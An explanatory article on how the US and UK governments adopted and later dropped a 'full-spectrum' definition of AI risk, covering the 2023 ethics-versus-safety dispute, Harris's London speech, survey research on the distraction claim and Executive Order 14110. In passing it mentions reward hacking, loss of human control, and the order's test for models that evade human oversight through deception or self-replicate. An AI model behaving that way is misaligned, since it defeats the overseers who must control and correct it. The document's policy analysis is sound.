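# Government adoption and later abandonment of "full-spectrum" AI risk, 2023 to 2026

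## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety before November 2023

In autumn 2023 the United States government adopted a broad official definition of AI safety, and the British government adopted part of it. Vice President Kamala Harris set out the definition in London on 1 November 2023, when she asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", according to the White House transcript. This covered threats to humanity as a whole, such as AI-designed bioweapons, and threats to individuals, communities and institutions, such as a wrongful imprisonment caused by biased facial recognition. Two days earlier President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal agencies that dealt with both kinds of threat, and within days both governments had announced institutes to test AI models. The full-spectrum definition lasted little more than a year as official policy.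 President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and both governments dropped the part of the definition that concerned bias. In 2026 catastrophic risk returned to US policy, and that autumn the US institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

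Harris was combining two subjects whose specialists had spent much of 2023 arguing with each other in public. Researchers and campaigners in AI ethics study harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, deepfake abuse and disinformation. Those in AI safety study how more advanced systems might contribute to mass-casualty events, for example through bioweapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Many of them also worry about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

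### Two research communities

Ethics researchers work mostly on systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, with fairness, accountability and transparency as its main concerns. In a well-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial software classified the gender of faces across skin types and sexes. When such a system fails, ethics researchers tend to look for the cause in the training data, the institution that bought the system and the history behind both. They therefore generally propose regulation, a say for the people affected, and accountability for failures.

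Safety research grew out of philosophical work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more capable than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, made it a technical programme by setting out five problems for engineers. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. Another is scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work its supervisors cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, heavily influenced the field and treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

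The two programmes overlap at several points. For example, ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who try to interpret the inner workings of a model are both dealing with the opacity of the same systems. But each side had a standing complaint about the other. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers found calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to build into a model or a training run, while ethics researchers saw safety work as a distraction.

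AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to filter these for relevance, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined researchers in the same category. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random on the same network.

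The five-step figure is more informative because it comes with a baseline, and the gap it shows is real but moderate. Other numbers in the study fit less well with a picture of two separate camps. The study classed 51% of its 4,564 repeat authors as "mixed", meaning that their papers, taken together, matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the share was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the usual pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people have many co-authors. The sample also leaves out journals and preprints, and much of the argument of 2023 took place in open letters and newspapers.

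### The letters of 2023

The public dispute began in March with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They feared harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day outnumber and replace people. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed at first, according to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Goudarzi, 2023), and the institute's page has since listed 31,810 signatures.

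The first item in the letter's references was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had argued that large language models produce fluent text without understanding it and absorb bias from their vast training data. The four did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March they published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way, naming worker exploitation and "massive data theft", the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

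That charge goes a little too far. The signatories asked about propaganda and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line the DAIR authors quoted with approval. The signatories also called for liability for harm that AI causes. But they did not mention the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work was used to train it, whom the DAIR authors wanted in the conversation.

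The Future of Life Institute's funding intensified the disagreement. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, and Elon Musk had signed the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

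Two months later the safety side narrowed its message to one sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, opens with the declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed at launch, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. Like the ethics side, the organisers believed that their subject was neglected. They explained the statement's brevity in a preamble, part of which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), saying that people were already discussing a "broad spectrum" of AI risks but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe.

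Some also questioned the executives' motives for signing. Editors at the Los Angeles Times used the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and Gebru called the existential narrative a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

### The distraction claim and the reply to it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) defines the distraction argument as the claim that a focus on hypothetical future catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the real, immediate harms of current AI systems. The argument rests partly on a factual assumption that attention, funding and legislative time are scarce enough, and shared enough between the two concerns, that warnings about extinction reduce what cases of discrimination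 would otherwise get. Survey experiments later tested part of this assumption. The argument also needs a moral judgement that harms which are certain and fall mostly on marginalised people have a stronger claim on those resources. One can accept this judgement and still doubt the assumption about scarcity. Roytburg and Miller describe the feared result as "deferred justice", in which equity is always postponed until the speculative risks have been dealt with.

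Some critics also question motives. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a 2024 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argues that technology companies talk about existential risk to appear careful, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with nearer harms, and that political leaders do so to cover their own failures on present problems. The DAIR authors made a separate argument that does not depend on attention being limited. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" attributes agency to software and so shifts responsibility away from the companies that build and sell it.

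People on the safety side usually replied that the two concerns are complementary. For example, in the Center for AI Safety's release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked industry and governments to "also seriously confront" the possibility that future systems could threaten human existence. He compared this possibility to pandemics, which few people thought about before COVID-19, and implied that preparing for them earlier would have helped.

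The reply shows only that one person can hold both concerns. The critics were complaining about what newspapers, funders and legislators do when both concerns reach them at once, and a sentence of goodwill in a press release is little evidence about that. Not everyone on the safety side saw the concerns as complementary, either. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) contains an explicit argument that AI risk deserves the larger share of attention, because short-term issues may matter less over time and safe superintelligence might help to solve the other threats to humanity. That is close to the ranking the ethics critics objected to.

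The two sides still cooperated in some practical ways. On 25 October 2023, a week before Harris spoke, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, published a joint letter calling for three US policies, including licensing, to address both present harms and emerging threats.

The two sides found it easier to share concerns than to agree on law. The pause letter's proposals depended on how powerful a model was, and Mitchell objected that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4". The DAIR statement called for builders of generative systems to disclose their training data and model architectures and to be accountable for their products' outputs. A rule confined to systems beyond GPT-4 would not cover software that leads police to the wrong man, the kind of case the ethics side had been studying for years.

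### What US policy already contained

Federal officials had been working on that kind of case before the letters appeared. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which its Office of Science and Technology Policy released in October 2022, consists of five principles for the protection of the public:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
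- notice and explanation
- human alternatives, including a person who can reconsider a decision when the system gets it wrong

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covers any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources such as healthcare and government benefits. It notes that simpler tools can do the same harm as advanced ones, and gives examples from patient care, hiring and credit. The White House attached a disclaimer saying that the Blueprint was non-binding and not US government policy.

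The next document came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, and companies follow its guidance mainly because customers, courts and other agencies treat doing so as good practice. Congress directed NIST in a 2020 act to produce a framework for AI, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that January for voluntary use. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including validity, safety, security and being "fair with harmful bias managed". According to IAPP's *NIST launches AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves hoped the framework would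 advance civil rights and equity along with innovation.

The framework also addresses concerns of the safety side. NIST's staff wrote that AI risks can be long-term or short-term and have a high or low probability. They advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying AI where severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risk. A federal agency had thus covered both kinds of danger in a single sentence nine months before Harris named the combination, though in technical guidance that companies did not have to follow.

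On 21 July, the White House announced *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which seven firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for biosecurity and cybersecurity dangers and for broader effects on society. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), develop watermarks or similar signs for AI-generated content, and prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Eight more companies made commitments in September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Compliance with both sets of commitments was voluntary.

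Biden's officials had said in July that they were drafting an executive order. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers the president already has from the Constitution and existing statutes. It can set agencies tasks and deadlines. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI systems. An executive order reaches private companies only where an existing law lets an agency make demands of them. Because it needs no vote in Congress, a later president can revoke it alone.

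Government testing institutes are a newer kind of body. They examine AI models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and faulty safeguards, and develop the methods for doing so. Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in her London speech, to create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", and the Commerce Department housed it within NIST. Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute the same month. Neither institute could license a model or keep one off the market, so both relied on developers to give them access. It was up to ministers and officials to decide which dangers "safety" in the institutes' names would cover.

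## Harris's London speech and its use of the word existential

In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, Harris gave the Biden administration's answer to what AI "safety" should cover. The British government's AI Safety Summit opened the same day at Bletchley Park, and she was to join it on the second day. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) put the audience at around 250, from companies, campaign groups, universities and foreign partners. Harris spoke for about a quarter of an hour.

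### From bioweapons to a lost health plan

Harris began with the benefits she expected from AI, such as new medicines, better harvests and help against climate change. She then named the dangers of cyberattacks on a larger scale than any before and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. People often call these the "existential threats of AI", she said, because they could endanger the very existence of humanity. According to the White House transcript, she paused there, called the threats profound, said they demanded global action, and moved on.

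In both examples, people use AI to attack other people. Harris did not mention, in this passage or later, loss of human control, the possibility that an advanced system might act against its makers' wishes and nobody could stop it. Many safety researchers worry about that possibility most. Shortly before the summit, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had warned that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", a line quoted in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, an essay by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

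Harris's two examples did not justify the word "existential" either. A weapon that endangered millions would be a catastrophe on the scale of a large war, but most of the world's eight billion people could survive it. To argue that such a weapon threatened extinction, Harris needed a further claim, for instance that an engineered pathogen could spread worldwide before anyone had a defence, and she did not make one. She was already using "existential" loosely before she came to her cases from daily life.

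Harris said some threats were already causing harm and, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave four examples, each as a question. When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asked whether it was not existential for democracy when a flood of AI-made disinformation leaves people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction.

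Harris named no company, victim or court case. She also committed herself to less by asking questions than she would have by making a plain statement, because her listeners supplied the answers. Journalists did so at once. The New York Times ran the headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", according to a White House press summary, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future of AI* (The American Presidency Project). The next day a reporter told her she had described disinformation as an existential threat to democracy, and she did not correct this.

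Harris drew her full-spectrum definition of AI safety from the four cases, and it listed "our most vulnerable populations" beside humanity as a whole, individuals, communities and institutions. The definition was a flat statement in the text her office gave reporters beforehand, but on stage she added the words "I offer", which made it sound more like a proposal to the other governments at the summit.

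Little in the remaining ten minutes or so concerned mass casualties. Harris said developers would have to submit safety test results to the government, and that companies had promised to keep their models secure from bad actors. Otherwise she talked about a reporting programme for unsafe AI in hospitals, tools for recognising synthetic media, discrimination, workers' rights, and the need for legislation. She rejected the idea that a government must either protect the public or advance innovation, calling it a "false choice".

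### What the White House intended

Shortly before Harris spoke, her office sent reporters a background note by an unnamed White House official. The official gave the speech three goals: to define AI safety and urge other governments to address the whole range of risk, to set out a vision of AI in the public interest, and to present American measures as a model for the world. The official wrote that "many voices" in the policy debate wanted governments and companies to give catastrophic threats "an overriding focus". In response, the official said, the administration agreed that such threats were profound, but Harris would use her time in Britain to argue for action on harms to individuals and communities too.

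So the speech deliberately entered the dispute between the two research communities and leaned towards the ethics side. Other officials confirmed this to Politico, whose reporters called the passage on present harms a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak and his summit. The Tech Oversight Project, a US group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reprinted their article in its press release *FLASHBACK* (2024).

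The official also explained that when Harris asked "existential to whom?", as she often had, her point was that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity while present harms "can feel existential to individuals". That wording carefully limits the claim to how a harm feels to the person who suffers it. Harris went further at Bletchley Park on 2 November. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, Harris (2023) argued that existential threats should be defined by whom they may harm as well as by what they are, so the definition may differ with the people involved.

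Her staff were not consistent about the full spectrum either. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) includes a background note on the summit sessions in which a White House official described the full spectrum as threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". The list no longer mentioned humanity as a whole. This may have been hasty drafting, but anyone who relied on the note would have thought the phrase meant only present harms. Green also recorded that Harris did not answer a shouted question about whether AI would "exterminate us", but this is weak evidence of anything, since politicians ignore most shouted questions.

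The measures that Harris announced that day leaned the same way. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) sets them out:

- a US AI Safety Institute, with work on both dangerous capabilities and algorithmic discrimination
- draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, with safeguards where it affects people's rights or safety, and ways to appeal
- endorsements by other countries of a US declaration on the responsible military use of AI
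- more than $200 million from ten foundations, for purposes such as protecting democracy and rights and helping workers through AI-driven change
- smaller projects on fraudulent phone calls that use cloned voices, on labels for authentic government content, and on a pledge about governments' use of AI that respects rights

Harris said 30 countries had joined the military declaration, but the fact sheet lists 31 by name. Part of the institute's work dealt with mass-casualty risks from advanced models, but nothing else in the package did. The administration had put its main measures on those risks into the executive order two days earlier, so the speech alone is unrepresentative of its policy.

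### The argument with and without the word

Harris did not set out a formal argument, but the passage on existential threats can bear this reconstruction:

1. Existential threats from AI demand action.
2. AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons are existential threats, because they could endanger humanity.
3. A lost health plan, deepfake abuse, wrongful imprisonment and mass disinformation are existential as well, for the people or institutions they strike.
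4. Therefore these harms also demand action, and AI safety must cover both groups of threats.

The argument commits the fallacy of equivocation because it uses "existential" in two senses. In the first two steps the word means a threat to the survival of humanity, and in the third it means something that ruins a life. Someone who accepts the opening premise because extinction would be uniquely bad and permanent has no reason yet to extend it to a lost health plan, however cruel the loss. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits had used the word in another sense before Harris did. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, published in July 2023, Eisikovits worried that AI would make people question their own humanity.

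One defence, suggested by the question "existential to whom?", is that Harris may have had a single meaning in mind, on which a threat is existential for something if that thing might cease to exist. The disinformation case fits this meaning because a democracy can end, and the man without a health plan fits if the treatment he loses was keeping him alive. The woman and the prisoner's family fit badly, since they go on existing, though perhaps in misery. This meaning also makes the word much less useful to a government deciding which risks to deal with first, because every lethal hazard, including an icy road, is existential for somebody.

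Harris could have argued for most of what she wanted without the word "existential." If governments should act on serious harms that they have the means to reduce, then both wrongful imprisonment and bioweapon attacks deserve action. This argument is sound, and people on both sides of the 2023 dispute could accept it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had made a similar point in a reply in May, but neither his reply nor this argument settles how much money, staff or legislative time each problem should get.

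Wrongful arrest and human extinction are different kinds of threat. A court can free a man arrested because of a false match and award him compensation, though it cannot give him back the years, whereas extinction cannot be remedied at all. Investigators can also find and count wrongful arrests, but there has been no AI-made pandemic to study, so officials have to test models for dangerous abilities in advance and guess at the probabilities. Finally, a police force or an insurer can stop using a faulty tool, but only a developer, or someone with power over developers, can keep a dangerous model from the public.

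One could instead connect the two kinds of threat through cause and effect. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, a single overwhelming event, from accumulative existential risk, in which lesser harms build up until a society can no longer cope. If she is right, disinformation that weakens a democracy might raise the chance of a later catastrophe, giving a government concerned about extinction a reason to act on it now. Harris's disinformation example came closest to this argument, but she did not make it, and it would need evidence for each causal step. It would also do little for the woman in her deepfake example, whose claim to help does not depend on what happens to civilisation.

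Harris's definition can be reasonable even if her argument for it fails, because a definition is a decision about how to use a word. Other fields use "safety" as broadly as she did. Aviation authorities, for example, deal with turbulence injuries as well as crashes. But people usually treat discrimination as a question of rights and fairness, and a lender that unjustly rejects black applicants does wrong without being unsafe in the ordinary sense. Officials who put both kinds of harm under one heading still have to decide how much work to devote to each.

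### Reactions in Washington, London and the press

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, praised Harris on the day of the speech for what they called an "inclusive" definition of AI safety. In *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023), they described it as a significant step in the right direction and said that Congress now had to pass comprehensive laws. They had lobbied for this message in a letter dated 31 October, in which they asked Harris to press for urgent attention to existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities (Markey and Jacobs, 2023).

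Campaign groups were equally pleased. On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than 15 allied organisations commended Harris for taking on the AI harms of today over "industry-led talking points". They took her to be choosing between the two concerns more than combining them. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a March 2024 letter in which the research organisation and others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, urged the US institute to keep a broad view of AI safety. The letter insisted that work on "theoretical" risks begins with the ways AI is harming people now. Harris had not said that current harms must come first, and it is hard to see why checking whether a model helps people to make pathogens should wait for audits of hiring software.

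Writers who cared mainly about catastrophic risk disagreed about Harris. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, published in July 2024 as she became the likely Democratic candidate for president, says she had acknowledged the existential risks of AI and called for legislation to tackle them. The claim about legislation is somewhat generous, because she made that call while talking about companies that put profit ahead of customers, communities and democracy, some minutes after she had finished discussing bioweapons. Still, she asked for laws to strengthen "AI safety", which by her own definition includes threats to humanity as a whole.

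A columnist in a student newspaper, the Daily Free Press, took the opposite view. *Apathy, accountability and misunderstanding in AI governance*, also from 2024, makes the sharpest complaint about vocabulary, that Harris "abuses the term" by stretching it to personal hardships, when truly existential risks are usually terminal and affect later generations. This is the equivocation objection, and it is correct but limited. The columnist also accused her of failing to address the dangers of machines at least as capable as people. This is fair too, given her silence on loss of control, but the columnist's own list of existential risks includes engineered pandemics, and Harris had mentioned bioweapons.

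The most hostile review, *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) in the conservative Spectator Australia, objected that people already throw the elderly off health plans, spread lies and jail the innocent without help from machines, and that AI is supposed to make up for human error. It is reasonable to compare AI with human performance, and AI may well do better for some uses. But a fault in one widely used system can recur in every case it handles, far more than one careless clerk could affect. The objection would also apply equally to the dangers that the writer took seriously, since people made biological weapons and broke into computers long before AI.

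The same writer said that AI had not yet become a partisan issue but predicted that it would. In this prediction, Elon Musk, the former Downing Street adviser Dominic Cummings and the "tech-y right" would warn that AI could kill everyone, while Harris and Meta's Nick Clegg would treat such warnings as a cover for what they saw as the real problem, bias. This division was crude even at the time, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement in May and belonged to neither camp.

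British critics complained mostly about the timing. According to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023), some executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow the summit, and Harris had invited research groups to a closed embassy event that might require them to leave Bletchley early. A founder of a London AI firm said this undermined the summit's core focus. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. British officials denied any irritation. A Downing Street source in The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* was pleased with the "strong cast list", and Bilbassy-Charters reported that Sunak told Harris that evening her speech was "incredibly significant".

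Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, responded by telling reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". Companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, he said, and he counted those as near-term risks. He was correcting an assumption in much of the debate that harm to individuals is near and harm to humanity is far off. But he did not answer the White House's complaint, because Harris wanted attention for discrimination and disinformation, and Clifford was talking about the most powerful models.

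### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

The policy of acting on both kinds of risk assumes that attention to one does not reduce attention to the other. Ethics critics had argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim with three survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a paid online panel, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

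Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants of each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not drive the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three scales: how capable AI is of causing the outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If the distraction claim held for public opinion, people who had read about existential threats should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did.

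In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, some will look significant by chance, so the last column gives their adjusted P values.

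| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
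| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause catastrophes. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on concern about immediate harms are also positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero after adjustment. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment. The distraction claim predicts such a drop, and the result only just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The coefficient and unadjusted P value from that experiment imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large loss of concern is unlikely in that sample.

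However, the two impact results are further apart than sampling error would usually explain. The second sample was half British, while the third was entirely American. Participants in the second experiment also rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while those in the third rated all of them. The published estimates do not separate these two possible explanations, so the result for Americans may not hold in Britain.

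The experiments also leave out much of what the critics had in mind. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from months of news coverage. They could rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, which come closer to a choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. No group read a message that combined both dangers, as Harris's did. A survey of the public also cannot show how the editors, funders and officials the critics targeted would respond.

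Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich announcement she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some safety writers went further. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. The post also objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" for existential risk, and takes it as a sign that any bias she had ran against her result. That is a fair reason to trust the researchers' honesty, but their evidence is about public opinion, not budgets.

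In a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. This agrees with the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave to immediate harms, but it does not replicate their test, because a message can fail to mobilise people without making them care less about something else. The finding gives campaigners who worry mainly about extinction a practical reason to talk about jobs and mental health as well.

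## How Executive Order 14110 covered both kinds of risk

Harris's speech imposed no obligations, but Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to officials and companies. The order covered both discrimination and bioweapons, but Biden used different legal tools for each. He told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful AI models, under a law meant for national defence. On discrimination, he mostly told agencies to write guidance, reports and plans, and the strictest rules covered only the government's own use of AI.

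### One sentence and eight principles

In a single sentence in section 1 of the order, Biden wrote that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers and weaken their position, stifle competition and pose risks to national security. He did not rank these dangers, and he did not mention human extinction there or in the eight principles of section 2.

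Each principle has its own section of instructions later in the order. The table gives one instruction for each, with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023.

| Principle | Section | Example of an instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Safe and secure AI | 4 | Commerce must require reports from developers of the most powerful models | 90 days |
| 2(b) Innovation and competition | 5 | The National Science Foundation must start a pilot scheme that shares computing power and data with researchers | 90 days |
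| 2(c) Workers | 6 | The Labor Department must publish best practices for employers | 180 days |
| 2(d) Equity and civil rights | 7 | The Attorney General must report on AI in criminal justice | 365 days |
| 2(e) Consumers | 8 | The health department must set up an AI task force | 90 days |
| 2(f) Privacy and civil liberties | 9 | NIST must write guidelines for judging a technique that hides individuals' data | 365 days |
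| 2(g) The government's own use of AI | 10 | The White House budget office must tell agencies how to manage AI risks | 150 days |
| 2(h) Leadership abroad | 11 | Commerce must plan how to promote AI standards worldwide | 270 days |

Principle 2(a) is closest to the concerns of the safety side. Biden called for standardised tests of AI systems before people use them, and for action on the "most pressing security risks", including those in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Principle 2(d) is closest to the ethics side. Biden wrote that AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and that his administration would not tolerate its use against people who already lacked equal opportunity. He cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk management framework as steps to build on. Three more principles, on workers, consumers and privacy,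 also deal mainly with present harms. But the section on safety and security takes up about ten pages, compared with about four for the section on civil rights.

The order covered both kinds of risk but did not call both of them safety. It had one principle for safe and secure AI and a separate one for civil rights, whereas Harris used "AI safety" in London for everything from bioweapons to a lost health plan.

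The order did not keep the two kinds of risk completely separate, though. Its definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". It covered non-consensual intimate images, the subject of Harris's deepfake example, in its section on safety and security. It also told the health department to set up an "AI safety program" for hospitals and clinics, the one programme where it used "safety" much as Harris did, to track harm to patients, "including through bias or discrimination".

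### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

To make developers report on dangerous models, the drafters first had to define them. They chose the term "dual-use foundation model". A model of this kind has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, generally without labels added by people, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The drafters gave three tests for such a risk:

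1. The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.
3. It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model had to meet only one of the tests. The words "such as by" introduce the list, so a model that posed another serious risk to security or public health could also have qualified. A model met the definition even if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching its dangerous abilities. This makes sense because people can sometimes remove safeguards, especially when a developer has posted a model's weights on the internet, a danger section 4.6 mentions.

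The third test covers loss of human control, which Harris left out of her speech. Its wording could describe either a model that deceives its operators or a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. The drafters probably had the first possibility at least partly in mind, because elsewhere in the order they asked companies to report on a model's potential for "self-replication or propagation".

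None of the three tests concerns discrimination. A program that unfairly rejects older job applicants would fall outside the definition no matter how many people it harmed, and most such programs are also far too small to qualify.

A developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. For the reporting duty, the drafters therefore used the amount of computing that goes into training as a stand-in for danger. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to these models and machines:

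- any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on whole or decimal numbers
- any model that learned primarily from biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, and whose training used more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with fast links between its machines, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training

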